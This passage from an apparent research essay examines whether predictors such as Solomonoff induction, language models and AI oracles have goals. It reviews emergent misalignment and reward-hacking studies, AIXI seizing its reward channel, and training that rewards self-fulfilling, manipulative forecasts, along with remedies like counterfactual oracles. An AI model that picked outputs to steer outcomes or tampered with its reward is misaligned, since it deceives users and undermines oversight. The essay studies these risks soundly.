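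An inner optimiser closely resembles the agents' program. Each fits the past data for its own reasons, so past performance can't distinguish it from an honest predictor. But we have different reasons to expect each one. The Solomonoff predictor automatically includes every program, so the agents are certainly in the sum, and only their weight is in doubt. Training produces one network, which contains an inner optimiser only if the adjustments lead to one. The argument by porby about training on existing text is a reason to think that less likely.

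*Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* extends the anthropic update to convolutional networks large enough to simulate the Game of Life. This is correct in principle, but a network that has to produce a forecast within a few hundred layers can't simulate enough steps of the game for life to evolve. For existing networks, planning that was reinforced because it was useful in training is a more plausible source of inner goals than simulated aliens.

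### Models that imitate people with goals

Language models are also trained on text shaped by goals. Most of it comes from people who wanted something, such as to sell a car or win an argument, and a model can't predict their sentences well without capturing how those aims affect what they write.

A predictor can weigh the possible writers of a text much as Solomonoff prediction weighs programs. Suppose an email comes from either an honest adviser, with probability 0.9, or a swindler, with probability 0.1. It contains three phrases, each four times as likely in a swindler's email as in an honest adviser's. The odds that a swindler wrote it rise from 1:9 to 64:9, a probability of about 88%. A good predictor will now mostly continue the email as a swindler would. If someone sends the result, it may deceive its reader, but the aim of deceiving belongs to the imitated swindler, and the predictor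 chose no word for its effect on the reader.

A base model, which is trained only to predict text, treats an instruction as text to continue. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, shows a small one doing so. One would expect this from a predictor with no standing aim of being helpful, but it is weak evidence about hidden aims, because a model concealing such an aim would produce the same text.

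Recent research suggests that the imitated characters still matter after further training. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) describes a view on which later training assembles the assistant from personas the model has already learned, so the assistant inherits their traits. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) studied models that behave badly in many settings after training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, and found an internal feature linked to the change, which it calls a "toxic persona". *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026) summarises a related experiment in which models first learned facts about reward hacks from text. They then reliably learned to exploit the reward when reinforcement learning gave them the opportunity.

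Together these findings make it likely that predicting text gives a network what it needs for goal-directed behaviour. They don't show that a base model pursues one goal across different texts, because the misbehaviour appeared after researchers trained the models further.

They bear even less on the Solomonoff predictor. *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (2025) argues that language models are related to it, and Sterkenburg notes that researchers regularly use Solomonoff's theory to help explain deep learning. But an approximation can share the ideal's general preference for simple patterns without sharing its weights on particular programs. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) points out that computable approximations don't always converge, so the predictions of two of them may keep differing however much data they receive. The malign-prior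 argument depends on a difference of perhaps 20 bits between programs that no network could run. The simulated agents in that argument also differ from a language model's personas, which come from human authors whose writing is in its training data. The agents would leave no trace in the data until the bit they changed.

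## What would count as a predictor having a goal

In the 2011 thread about Karl's scheme, one commenter thought the argument might go away if people stopped using the word "goal". The commenter said that a laptop has no goal of showing its owner a website. It just runs a browser, and a browser that fills in the address after two letters is only slightly cleverer. The commenter said an advanced predictor will also just follow its program, and if it needs more information to answer a question, it will get it. Another participant objected that this last claim assumes a goal without using the word.

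They disagreed about what the machine would do even without using the word "goal". A definition of "goal" helps only if it ties having a goal to a difference in behaviour or mechanism. Four accounts do this clearly enough to apply to the same four systems: the exact Solomonoff predictor, the prediction-seeking agent, AIXI, and a predictor that its owners keep retraining on data its own forecasts have changed.

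### Treating a system as if it wanted something

In *True Believers*, the philosopher Dennett (1981) describes three ways to predict what a thing will do. We can use physics, as a cook does in predicting what will happen to a pot left on the burner. We can rely on the thing's design, as when we predict when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. With people, we use the *intentional stance*. We work out what a person ought to believe, given what they have seen, and what they ought to want, then predict that they will act on both. For Dennett, anything whose behaviour is "reliably and voluminously predictable" in this way really has beliefs. *Precis of the intentional stance* (1988) adds that this holds "whatever its innards".

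This standard is easy to meet. Dennett applies the intentional stance to chess computers, thermostats and clams, and reports an electrician's remark that lightning always wants to find the best way to ground but sometimes gets tricked into a second-best path.

The intentional stance suits the exact Solomonoff predictor well. Nobody can run the formula, so in practice we guess its output after a long record by asking what a tireless reasoner who prefers short explanations would conclude. That guess depends almost entirely on the beliefs we attribute to the predictor, and the only desire we need to add is a desire to report them. If we also assume that it wants an easily predictable world, our guesses get worse, because we would then expect it to distort its probabilities to make the world more predictable. For AIXI and the prediction-seeking agent, we have to assume a desire for reward or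 for accuracy to predict anything they do.

It is hard to infer a goal from behaviour because different combinations of beliefs and desires can produce the same behaviour. A forecaster who announces a 97% chance of a bank run may believe that number, or may believe 90% and exaggerate to make the run more likely. For a Solomonoff predictor, the formula fixes the beliefs once we have chosen a universal machine. If the predictor printed a different probability from the one the formula gives, a goal would be one possible explanation.

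### Which description is shorter

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turn Dennett's idea into a calculation. An observer records a system's inputs $x$ and outputs $y$ and compares two kinds of explanation. A *device* description maps inputs to outputs directly. An *agent* description names a utility function and assumes that the system usually takes the best action for it. If the observer starts with even odds, Bayes' rule gives

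$$P(\text{agent}\mid x,y)=\frac{M_g(y\mid x)}{M_g(y\mid x)+M_d(y\mid x)}$$

where $M_g$ is the probability of the outputs averaged over all the agent descriptions and $M_d$ is the same average for devices. In the ideal version, each description of length $\ell$ gets weight $2^{-\ell}$. This is the Solomonoff prior again, applied to explanations of a machine.

Orseau and colleagues tried a simpler version on a triangle moving around a grid with four coloured balloons. When the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon, the calculation favoured "agent" over "device" by about 940 to 1. When it ran in circles for 25 steps, the calculation favoured "device" by hundreds of millions to one. It also favoured "device" for a triangle that followed walls, whose movement is better explained by the rule "turn when there is a wall in front" than by a desire to avoid walls.

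The informal example of AlphaGo's policy network is more relevant to predictors. The network takes a board position and outputs a move without searching ahead. Describing it as a device requires a huge list of apparently arbitrary weights, but describing it as an agent requires only a few words, such as "it wants to win at Go". By this standard, a system can count as an agent even if it doesn't consider the future.

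Whether a predictor counts as an agent or a device depends on what each description has to include. The exact Solomonoff predictor is uncomputable, so no device program reproduces it, but consider a bounded predictor whose method takes 500 bits to write down, and suppose a rule for scoring forecasts takes another 50. The device description takes 500 bits. The agent description, on which the predictor announces whatever it expects to score best, takes 550 bits if it must include the predictor's beliefs, and "device" is then favored by $2^{50}$ to 1. But the formula for comparing the descriptions counts only the agent's utility function and takes the model of the environment as given. If the observer supplies the predictor's own beliefs as that model, the agent description of the same predictor takes 50 bits and is favored by $2^{450}$ to 1.

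Orseau and colleagues noticed that agent descriptions aren't penalised for the computation needed to find the best action. If the observer penalises device programs for being slow, everything may start to look like an agent, so they suggest doubling the length penalty on goals to compensate. They present the result as a subjective probability that depends on the observer's prior.

A record of guesses may not show whether a system has a goal. A prediction-seeking agent makes the same guesses as a pure predictor when it can only guess and knows that its guesses change nothing. Once the agent can use a delusion box, "it wants easy predictions" describes its behaviour across many environments much more briefly than a list of reactions does.

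### Whether the system would act differently in a different world

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) propose that agents are systems that "would adapt their policy if their actions influenced the ...". They object to tests based only on what a system does, because such a test could count a rock as an agent if it happened to be exactly the right size to block a pipe. The rock fails their test because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

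In one example, a mouse starts in the middle of three squares. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9, and the floor is icy, so the mouse reaches the square it chose only 75% of the time. Choosing right gets the cheese 70% of the time, and choosing left gets it 30% of the time. If the experimenters change the setup so that the cheese is usually on the left, and the mouse can find this out, it will start choosing left.

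The mouse must be able to find out about the change. Kenton and colleagues' test changes a *mechanism*, so the change applies over many trials and the system can learn about it. They distinguish this from a change to a single trial after learning has finished.

No system would pass the test for being an agent if the evidence were held fixed, so applying the test that way to the exact predictor is misleading. If the past bits stay the same and only what happens after the forecast changes, the predictor outputs the same number, which makes it seem not to be an agent. But AIXI would also take the same action after the same history, and a person who hadn't heard that a bridge had collapsed would still set off towards it.

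So the predictor's forecasts do change, but only once the change reaches the evidence. Suppose customers stop panicking when they read a high forecast of a bank run. The records will then contain fewer runs, and the forecasts will fall. The one-line definition alone might therefore count the exact predictor as having a goal.

The full definition also requires the response to disappear when the system's output has no effects, and this condition excludes the predictor. Imagine that the predictor prints its forecasts in a sealed room, where nobody reads or scores them, while a newspaper's forecasts continue to cause panics. The records still show how customers react, so the predictor's forecasts still follow those reactions. It responds to the newspaper's influence just as it would to its own. A prediction-seeking agent in the same position would gain no more from one output than from another,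 so it has no reason to change its output when it learns about the customers. AIXI likewise chooses actions only for their effect on reward.

Surprisingly, some predictors do pass. In actor-critic reinforcement learning, a *critic* estimates the reward for each available action, and an *actor* takes the action with the highest estimate. If $Y$ is the critic's estimate for that action and $R$ is the reward that follows, Kenton and colleagues classify the critic as an agent with utility

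$$-(R-Y)^2$$

The predictor only makes predictions, but its estimates adapt because someone scores them. If the score no longer depended on the estimates, training could not improve it by changing them.

The same reasoning distinguishes the exact predictor from a network trained on log loss. Suppose we instead score predictions by the absolute difference between the predicted probability and the outcome. When a 0 has probability 5/6, the best prediction is now to assign it probability 1, which cuts the expected error from about 0.28 to 0.17. Training under this rule would change the network's output to 1. The exact predictor would still output 5/6, because its formula doesn't include a score.

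Strictly, Kenton and colleagues would use "agent" for the network together with its training. They say that a frozen reinforcement-learning policy generally fails their test because it no longer adapts, while the process that trained it passes. Similarly, a thermostat won't change its behaviour if someone rewires the heater to cool the room, but its designers would have built it differently if they had known the heater would work that way.

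### How well a goal predicts behaviour

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, replace the yes-or-no answer with a number. They ask how much better an observer can predict a system's decisions by assuming that it pursues a particular utility function $\mathcal{U}$. With logarithms to base 2, so that the answer comes out in bits, their measure is

$$\mathrm{MEG}_{\mathcal U}(\pi)=\max_{\pi'}\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{D}\Big(\log_2\pi'(D\mid \mathrm{Pa}_D)-\log_2\tfrac{1}{n_D}\Big)\Big]$$

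Here $\pi$ is the system's behaviour, $D$ is one of its decisions, $\mathrm{Pa}_D$ is the information it has when making that decision, and $n_D$ is its number of options. The model $\pi'$ represents a system that pursues $\mathcal{U}$. For each average utility the system could reach, the observer considers the most random behaviour that reaches it, to assume nothing except the goal, and then picks the model that best predicts the system's behaviour. MEG stands for maximum entropy goal-directedness.

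In another example, a mouse can go in either of two directions and heads for the cheese 80% of the time. The best model also gives that move a probability of 80%, which predicts each move 0.28 bits better than a coin flip does. A mouse that always heads for the cheese scores 1 bit, the maximum for a choice between two options. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 1 bit, because its behaviour is just as unlikely to be an accident.

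MacDermott and colleagues prove that the score is zero for any utility that the system's decisions can't affect. A Solomonoff predictor reading a sequence that its forecasts don't influence therefore scores zero for any utility that depends only on the next bit.

But the forecast does affect the log loss. Suppose the predictor rounds its forecasts to one of 16 values and has converged on the true probabilities. It then always outputs the value with the lowest expected log loss. If there are no ties, it scores $\log_2 16=4$ bits per forecast, the highest possible. So the predictor gets the highest score for the goal of minimizing its own loss, even though it has no measurable goal about the sequence.

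MacDermott and colleagues think that scoring a language model on the text it writes would tell us little, because any system that always gives the same output in the same situation gets the maximum score for some utility over its own outputs. The score is informative only if we choose a target in the world, but even then it may be misleadingly low if we leave out the variable that the system pursues.

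The score may also be low because the goal is easy. In an experiment on a small grid with a cliff, an optimal policy scored 37.8 when only one square counted as the goal, and 18.9 when four did (both using natural logarithms). With four goal squares, many ways of moving reached one, so reaching one was weaker evidence that the policy was pursuing the goal. An accuracy-seeking forecaster would likewise score low in a world where almost any announcement leads to a predictable outcome.

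Another of their theorems applies to AIXI in the cleaning robot example. If a system's actions can affect a target only through an intermediate variable, the system scores at least as high for that variable as for the target. AIXI's actions affect its reward only through the number in the register, so its behavior looks at least as directed at the register as at the reward. The theorem doesn't guarantee the same for the floor, because an action can change the register without affecting the floor.

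### The verdicts side by side

| System | Dennett | Orseau and colleagues | Kenton and colleagues | MacDermott and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact Solomonoff predictor | At most a wish to report its beliefs | No clear answer | Not an agent | Zero for the next bit, maximal for log loss |
| Prediction-seeking agent | Wants accurate predictions | Agent, if it can influence what it predicts | Agent | High for accuracy |
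| AIXI | Wants reward | Agent | Agent | High for reward, at least as high for the register |
| Predictor retrained on data it has changed | Depends on how well the stance predicts it | Device, if the retraining rule is short | Agent only together with its retraining | Rises as its forecasts settle on one outcome |

The accounts disagree about the exact predictor because its outputs match those of something that minimises log loss, although its formula never uses the loss. An observer who asks only whether the goal predicts the outputs will say that the predictor has the goal. Kenton and colleagues also ask whether the outputs depend on the goal, and the exact predictor's outputs do not.

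The last row depends on whether we count retraining as part of the system. The network is a fixed mapping from inputs to forecasts between rounds of retraining, but over many rounds its outputs change in response to what earlier outputs caused.

Tests for goals can disagree sharply about Vanessa Kosoy's machine, which predicts A or B according to past frequencies. Its predictions of B always come true and its predictions of A nearly always do, so it can largely determine which one happens. On MacDermott and colleagues' measure, its score for the goal "B happens" is 0 when it predicts B half the time, 0.28 bits (the same as the mouse's) when it predicts B 80% of the time, and 0.92 bits at 99%. But Orseau and colleagues' comparison would classify it as a device, because its rule is short and predicts the whole record, including the early part, when B was not yet favored.

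### Goals about outputs and goals about the world

"Minimise log loss" can describe a goal about which predictions to make or a goal about what happens in the world. When the text being predicted is already written, the loss ranks only the possible predictions. If people react to the forecast and so change what happens, the loss also ranks the possible futures.

This makes a general weakness of the behavioural accounts especially serious. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that we often can't tell from behaviour which of several similar goals a system has. A tennis player who wins may have wanted to win, or to win by a certain margin. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or just not to be hungry. In other cases they give, the answer depends on the formal model. If the mouse lives beside a black hole that swallows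 it whichever way it turns, even random wandering is optimal for the goal of entering the black hole. They conclude that a measurement of goal-directedness shows only how well a formal model fits a system.

A predictor's goal might be a low loss on the current word, a low total loss over all future words, or a low number in the file where someone records the loss. If the text is already written and the system can only print forecasts, all three goals would lead to the same forecasts. A perfect record on such text therefore can't show which goal the system has, or that it has any. There may still be a goal to discover, because the three would lead to different outputs once the system could influence later events or access the file.

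The earlier bank example, in which the chance of a run was 0.3 after a forecast below 0.5 and 0.95 after a higher one, can serve as a test. Suppose a predictor that models its own influence announces 0.95. It may have settled there because its first guess was 0.6, or because a near-certain run is easy to predict. To find out which, we can change the customers' reaction so that a low forecast reduces the chance of a run to 0.01, and let the predictor learn of the change. A low forecast now has an expected loss of 0.08 bits, against 0.29 for the high one. An agent that seeks accuracy will switch to 0.01, but a predictor that starts from 0.6 and repeatedly replaces its guess with the chance of a run if it announced that guess will still announce 0.95.

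Both forecasts would be accurate, but only the switch would indicate that the system selects among accurate forecasts based on the kind of world they produce. This test follows Kenton and colleagues' idea of changing what outputs do and making sure the system has information about the change, but it tests for a goal about the world. Checking whether the forecast responds to its own influence wouldn't be enough, because the repeated-guess predictor also responds to that influence.

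### The sense that matters for danger

Yudkowsky feared that a predictor would make plans to get hardware or data, and Muehlhauser feared that it would favour self-fulfilling forecasts. Both behaviours require the system to select outputs for their effects on the world. A goal about outputs alone wouldn't produce either behaviour, however well the system achieved it.

By this standard, Dennett's test is too broad. A thermostat passes it, and perhaps a predictor that only reports its beliefs does too. *A Matter of Time* (2026) gives a definition that is too narrow. It describes goal-directedness as the tendency of a self-maintaining system to preserve or restore the conditions it needs to keep going, and contrasts this with a target that a designer assigns to a machine. AIXI gets its target from a designer, so it would have no goal of this kind, yet it would still take over its reward channel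 if it expected more reward from doing so. The definition may be right for bacteria, but a system that doesn't meet it can still be dangerous.

Another recent test, Chiappetta and Mahari's Functional Intentionality Test, distinguishes knowing about consequences from using them. It draws on American case law and philosophical writing on intent, and *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes its five scales: purpose, foresight, volition, temporal commitment and coherence. Foresight requires a system to predict the consequences of its actions and let them inform its later decisions. A Solomonoff-style predictor with a reflective oracle predicts consequences, but they don't inform its decisions in the sense that matters here, because it has no preference among them. The exact formula fits the lowest level of the purpose scale, which is for purely reactive behaviour with no representation of a goal.

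*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) argues that inferring agency from behaviour alone is circular, and that we should look at the mechanisms that produce the behaviour. The malign-prior argument supports this, because no score based on a predictor's outputs could reveal the simulated agents before they acted. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that a lack of evidence for a goal doesn't imply that the goal is absent. They expect that reading a network's learned algorithm could one day work better, though in 2024 they considered such methods immature.

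Looking at only one component of a system can also mislead. Paul Christiano questioned the reliability of causal diagrams that show only the critic of an actor-critic system as an agent. On such a diagram, the critic has no incentive to influence the reward because it only tries to predict it. Kenton and colleagues agree that this conclusion would be wrong for the whole system. The critic and the actor together pursue reward just as a single agent would. So a predictor can have a goal only about its own error and still supply predictions to a machine or company that has goals about the world.

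## When training rewards a forecast for what it brings about

In the bank example, a forecast below 0.5 leads to a 0.3 chance of a run, and a higher forecast leads to a 0.95 chance, so 0.3 and 0.95 are both accurate if announced. Even if people always score the predictor by log loss, which of the two it learns to announce depends on how they train it.

### Four ways to train on the same bank

Suppose a predictor is trained on a fixed set of records covering 1,000 banks from a time when nobody published forecasts, and 200 of those banks suffered a run. The forecast with the lowest log loss on these records is 0.2. No forecast can change how many of these banks had runs, so none can lower its loss by making runs more or less common. Publishing the 0.2 afterwards would raise the chance of a run to 0.3 and make the forecast a little too low, but training did not select the forecast for its effect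 on runs.

Suppose the developers publish each forecast and retrain on the outcomes that follow. This works like the repeated-guess method, but with real outcomes instead of imagined ones. Forecasts that start at 0.4 end at 0.3, and forecasts that start at 0.6 end at 0.95. This process selects for consequences, because each forecast changes in response to what the previous one brought about. But retraining only closes the gap between forecast and outcome, so the final forecast depends on the first one.

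If developers run many copies and keep the ones that score best, accuracy decides the outcome. Suppose 100 copies each serve a different town, and 90 of them announce a 0.3 chance of a bank run while 10 announce 0.95. In each round, the developers score the copies on enough forecasts for luck to even out, then replace the 20 worst with duplicates of the 20 best. The number of copies announcing 0.95 grows from 10 to 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 over five rounds, by which time every town's bank faces a near-certain run. Every copy was accurate throughout, and the developers selected only for accuracy.

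This works only because each copy gets its score from the outcomes its own forecast produced. If all 100 copies forecast for one bank and a newspaper printed a single official forecast of 0.3, the copies announcing 0.95 would score badly and disappear.

Reinforcement learning can have the same effect as keeping the best copies, since a high reward makes the output that received it more likely. Suppose a network forecasts an event at 0.3 half the time and 0.95 the other half, and people's reactions make the event happen as often as forecast. If the reward is the negative log loss, announcing 0.95 gets a higher reward on average, so it becomes more common. An ordinary update on log loss treats the outcome as given and moves the forecast towards it. These movements average out to zero at both 0.3 and 0.95, so the network has no tendency to leave either value. Rewarding a language model for accurate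 forecasts, as Turtel and colleagues did, therefore adds a pressure towards predictable outcomes only if people see the rewarded forecasts in time to affect what happens.

| Procedure | Forecast for the bank | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| Fit a fixed set of old records | 0.2 | how often runs happened before |
| Retrain on new outcomes | 0.3 or 0.95 | the starting forecast |
| Keep the copies that score best | 0.95 | accuracy, including accuracy gained by causing a run |
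| Reward published forecasts for accuracy | 0.95, if the network tries both | the same |

*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) lists several ways a predictor could come to exploit its influence even though its developers never train it to. One is economic competition. If banks' customers subscribe to whichever forecasting service has the best record, the market selects among predictors as the developers selected among the 100 copies, even if nobody intends it. Another is that the network may have learned to search through possible forecasts and choose the one with the best expected score.

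Hudson also mentions generalisation, which makes training on fixed data less reassuring. Rubi and Johannes, in *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, point out that historical data contain no examples in which the predictor's own forecast affected the outcome. A network that honestly reports its probabilities and one that seeks the best score would therefore behave identically in training, but they could differ afterwards. If forecasts of 80% and 30% would each be accurate once announced, the score-seeker announces 80%, because that makes the outcome more predictable, while the honest network needs some other way to choose between them.

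Rubi and Johannes give a reason to expect training to produce an honest network rather than a score-seeker. Both have to estimate the probabilities, but the score-seeker must also calculate what to announce. This extra work never improves the score in training, so a preference for simple networks counts against the score-seeker. The argument is reasonable and fits what porby said about training on existing text. But it doesn't guarantee honesty, and it no longer applies once developers retrain on outcomes that the forecasts have changed.

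### Stable forecasts and optimal forecasts

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, gave names to the two results. A *performative* prediction is one that influences what it predicts. As before, let $L(q;p)$ be the expected loss from announcing $q$ when the true probability is $p$. A *stable* forecast $p_S$ and an *optimal* forecast $p_O$ satisfy

$$p_S=\arg\min_q L\big(q;\,U(p_S)\big)\qquad\qquad p_O=\arg\min_q L\big(q;\,U(q)\big)$$

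On the left, $q$ varies while the world stays as the stable forecast made it, whereas on the right the world changes with $q$. Under log loss, a forecast is stable exactly when it is a fixed point, so the bank has two stable forecasts. One of them, 0.95, is also optimal.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges to a stable point if the loss is smooth and curves strongly enough, and if small changes to the model cause only small changes in the data. Without these conditions, retraining may never settle, and in the drivers' case it would switch between 0 and 1 forever.

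Their own example is a coin whose bias depends on the forecast. With convenient numbers, let the chance of heads be

$$U(p)=0.65+0.25\,(p-0.5)$$

A forecast of 50% gives a 65% chance of heads, and each further ten points on the forecast add two and a half points to the chance. The penalty is the Brier score. Retraining from a first forecast of 0.3 gives 0.6, then 0.675, then 0.694, and approaches 0.7, the only fixed point. But 0.7 doesn't get the best score:

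| Forecast | True chance of heads afterwards | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 0.6875 | 0.216 |
| 0.70 (stable) | 0.70 | 0.210 |
| 0.80 (optimal) | 0.725 | 0.205 |

The expected Brier score is the sum of two parts, $(q-p)^2+p(1-p)$. The first is the forecaster's error, and the second measures how unpredictable the coin is. Moving the forecast from 0.7 to 0.8 adds about 0.006 to the first part but makes the coin lopsided enough to reduce the second by about 0.011. With log loss, the best forecast would be about 0.77. In the bank example, exaggerating beyond 0.95 gains nothing, because customers react the same way to every forecast above 0.5.

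So a forecaster that maximises its score may announce something false even when exactly one honest answer exists and any change in the forecast changes the resulting probability by a smaller amount. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that such cases exist for every score that strictly rewards honesty about events the forecaster can't affect. For two outcomes and the Brier score, the error is at most the steepest slope of $U$ times the forecast's distance from 50%. In the coin example this is 0.25 × 0.3, or 0.075, which is exactly the error of the 0.8 forecast. In their simulations of forecasts over five outcomes, with 948 randomly chosen linear reactions, the best-scoring forecast was on average 0.10 away from the probabilities it led to.

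Many machine learning researchers treat the optimum as the goal. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) note in *Outside the Echo Chamber* that stable models can be far from optimal, and they develop algorithms that minimise the loss directly while accounting for the model's influence on what it predicts. This makes sense when the loss measures something the user wants to reduce, such as money lost on bad loans. If the loss measures only prediction error, the same method applied to the bank would choose the forecast that brings about the run.

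Plain retraining is unlikely to reach the optimum by accident. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, explains that finding the optimum usually requires exploring how the world responds to different models, whereas anyone can check whether a single model is stable by retraining it once. The survey describes the problem as a special case of reinforcement learning in which the action is deploying a model. Searching for the optimum therefore involves comparing futures, which a Solomonoff predictor does not do. The developer's algorithm can make this comparison even if no network does.

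### Experiments with learners that could change their own task

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, tested whether learners would exploit such influence when their designers didn't want them to. The tests used very small systems, so that a learner with an incentive to cheat could easily find out how.

In one test, the learner predicts two random numbers that each average zero, so predicting zero for both gives the lowest expected squared error at the current step. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number will be exactly zero at the next step. Predicting just over 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the current expected squared error and removes all of the first number's variance one step later.

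In the other test, the learner plays a game against its own past action. Defecting adds 0.5 to the current reward and takes 1 off the next one. A learner that always cooperates gets 0 per step, and one that always defects gets −0.5. The designers train each learner only on its current reward, so it should defect. If it cooperates, it gives up current reward for a better future situation, which the designers wanted to rule out.

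Ordinary learners almost always passed both tests. Krueger and colleagues then added *population-based training*, which runs many learners in parallel and periodically replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. With large populations, the learners often failed, and more frequent copying led to more failures. The loss and reward had not changed, and each learner's own updates were still based only on the present step.

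One explanation is that copying every ten steps, for example, favours learners that do well over all ten, but failures also occurred when copying followed every step. Krueger and colleagues suggest that a learner that cooperates now probably also cooperated on the previous step, so it is already receiving the benefit. Its current reward then reflects its past behaviour, and selection on current reward keeps the cooperators.

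A similar correlation distorted the results of Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the average reward of each action, even though no population was involved. In 10 of 30 runs, the learner ended up cooperating most of the time. Because it usually repeated its last action, its experience was mostly of cooperating after cooperating, which earns 0, and defecting after defecting, which earns −0.5. The failures persisted in runs of 50,000 steps, but they depended on a specially arranged starting state and an artificial first memory. Without these, the learner always came to defect.

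Krueger and colleagues tried a remedy called *context swapping*, which moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step. If a learner makes its environment easier, a competitor then gets the benefit.

| Test | Without population-based training | With it | With context swapping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting two numbers | passed | often failed in large populations | close to ordinary training |
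| Game against the past self | passed | often failed in large populations | mostly close to ordinary training, but up to 20% cooperation with ten learners |
| The same game with Q-learning | 10 of 30 runs failed | not part of this test | no run failed |
| News recommendation | users changed | users changed faster, and their interests changed more | no clear improvement |

The last row comes from a simulated news service with ten types of reader and ten types of article. A small network learns to predict which article a reader will click, and places an article at the top of the page. Readers become more interested in the kind of article they see there, and those who like it are more likely to come back. The readership was therefore certain to change, and the experiment tested whether selecting the most accurate networks would increase that change.

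Population-based training produced more accurate networks sooner, and readers' interests drifted faster and further. It also changed readers' interests more than ordinary training did at the same level of accuracy, but only for networks that were right more than 60% of the time. Within a few hundred steps, a single type of reader usually made up nearly the whole audience. Context swapping mainly slowed learning in the runs without population-based training. Krueger and colleagues think context swapping is unsuitable here because the copies of the news service diverge, so a network moved to a new copy faces readers with different tastes.

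These experiments are six years old and used networks far simpler than any current language model. They show that a procedure for choosing among learners can reward influence that each learner's own training does not reward, but we can't learn from them how often this happens in practice. No one seems to have run a comparable test yet on a language model whose forecasts people act on.

Conditions in which training could reward a forecast for what it brings about are becoming common. *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (2026) studies language-model systems that help to generate and select their own training data, so that each update changes the data for the next. It treats the stable point, where further retraining leaves the model unchanged, as a sensible target, and works out how to draw statistical conclusions about it. It doesn't test whether such systems learn to make their own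 future data easier to predict. An experiment could test this by retraining a model over several rounds, with and without a step that keeps the best-scoring versions, and comparing how predictable the resulting data become.

### Forecasting as if nobody will read the forecast

One remedy is to ask for a forecast of what would happen if nobody read the forecast. In a 2012 discussion of Muehlhauser's argument, a participant proposed a predictor in which a quantum random event has some small probability of triggering the message "no predictions today". All its forecasts would describe what happens if it prints that message.

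Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, turned a similar idea into a training scheme called the *counterfactual oracle*. They assume the worst, an extremely capable agent that would manipulate its users if that raised its reward. With small probability an "erasure" occurs: nobody sees the answer, and an automatic system waits for the event and scores the forecast. Otherwise the oracle gets a reward of zero and its episode ends before anyone reads the answer. Its reward is

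$$R=I_E\,S(F,o)$$

where $I_E$ is 1 if an erasure occurs and 0 if not, $F$ is the quantity to predict, $o$ is the oracle's answer, and $S$ is a score that rewards honest forecasts. The oracle earns something only when its answer has no readers, so it can't gain by influencing them. Its best answer is the expected value of $F$ given an erasure.

In the bank example, this forecast is 0.2, the chance of a run when nobody publishes anything. Publishing it raises the chance to 0.3, so the forecast is slightly wrong but doesn't cause a panic. The method prevents the oracle from choosing an answer for its effects, but the answer can still change what customers do. Suppose customers are so used to daily forecasts that a day without one alarms them and raises the chance of a run to 0.6. The oracle would then announce 0.6, which would push the chance to 0.95.

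Armstrong and O'Rourke measured the loss of accuracy in a small experiment. A network predicted the profits of 26 imaginary companies, which ranged from 0 to 25 if nobody saw the forecast. Publishing a forecast changed a company's profit to 70% of its original value plus 60% of the forecast. For a company that would otherwise earn 6, a public forecast of 6 led to a profit of 7.8, and the only accurate public forecast was 10.5. The network's error fell to zero on hidden forecasts but not on public ones, where a perfect counterfactual forecaster would still have had a mean squared error of about 19.

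Sometimes people want this inaccuracy. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) notes that when we ask about future risks, we would like the warnings to prove false because we acted on them. It also describes a variant in which erasures happen only in the system's planning model, not in reality.

The original scheme needs many questions, because the oracle learns only from answers that are hidden from everyone. If one answer in a hundred is hidden, 1,000 training examples require about 100,000 questions. People must also be able to measure the result without the oracle's help. For example, to train it to predict whether a medical treatment works, they have to test the treatment in the cases where the answer was hidden.

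They must also avoid asking a second oracle the same question when the first one's answer disappears. Otherwise, the first oracle's best forecast has to account for people reading the second one's answer. Rubi and Johannes describe two companies, each with a counterfactual oracle that forecasts the price of semiconductors. Each oracle forecasts what will happen if its own answer is hidden but people read the other's. The two forecasts can match only at a fixed point, so the self-fulfilling forecasts return. Asking about a world with no oracles would avoid this, but such a world might be too different from ours for the forecast to be useful, and nobody can create examples of it for training.

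### Making the oracle blind to its consequences

Rubi and Johannes prefer a *consequence-blind* oracle, one that ignores every connection between its choice of forecast and the world it describes. It could still model how forecasts affect banks, but when predicting what customers would do, it could replace its own forecast with the output of a simple, fixed forecaster. If that forecaster always outputs 0.1, the oracle calculates a 0.3 chance of a run and announces 0.3. It doesn't have to find a fixed point, and no rule ranks one future above another.

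People would still have to choose the replacement forecaster carefully. For example, a simple one that always predicts 0.6 would lead the oracle to announce 0.95. The oracle also must not be able to influence the choice. Rubi and Johannes say they don't know how to train an oracle to be consequence-blind.

A weaker property is *myopia*, which means considering only the present forecast and not later ones. A myopic oracle won't give a bad forecast today to get easier questions tomorrow. It could still prefer 0.95 to 0.3, since the run affects the forecast it is making now. Myopia also has to apply to the whole training process. The learners in Krueger and colleagues' game were myopic in their own updates, but the procedure that copied the best of them undid their myopia. Bengio and co-authors apply a requirement of this kind, consequence-invariance, to training as well as to the predictor.

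### Changing what the score rewards

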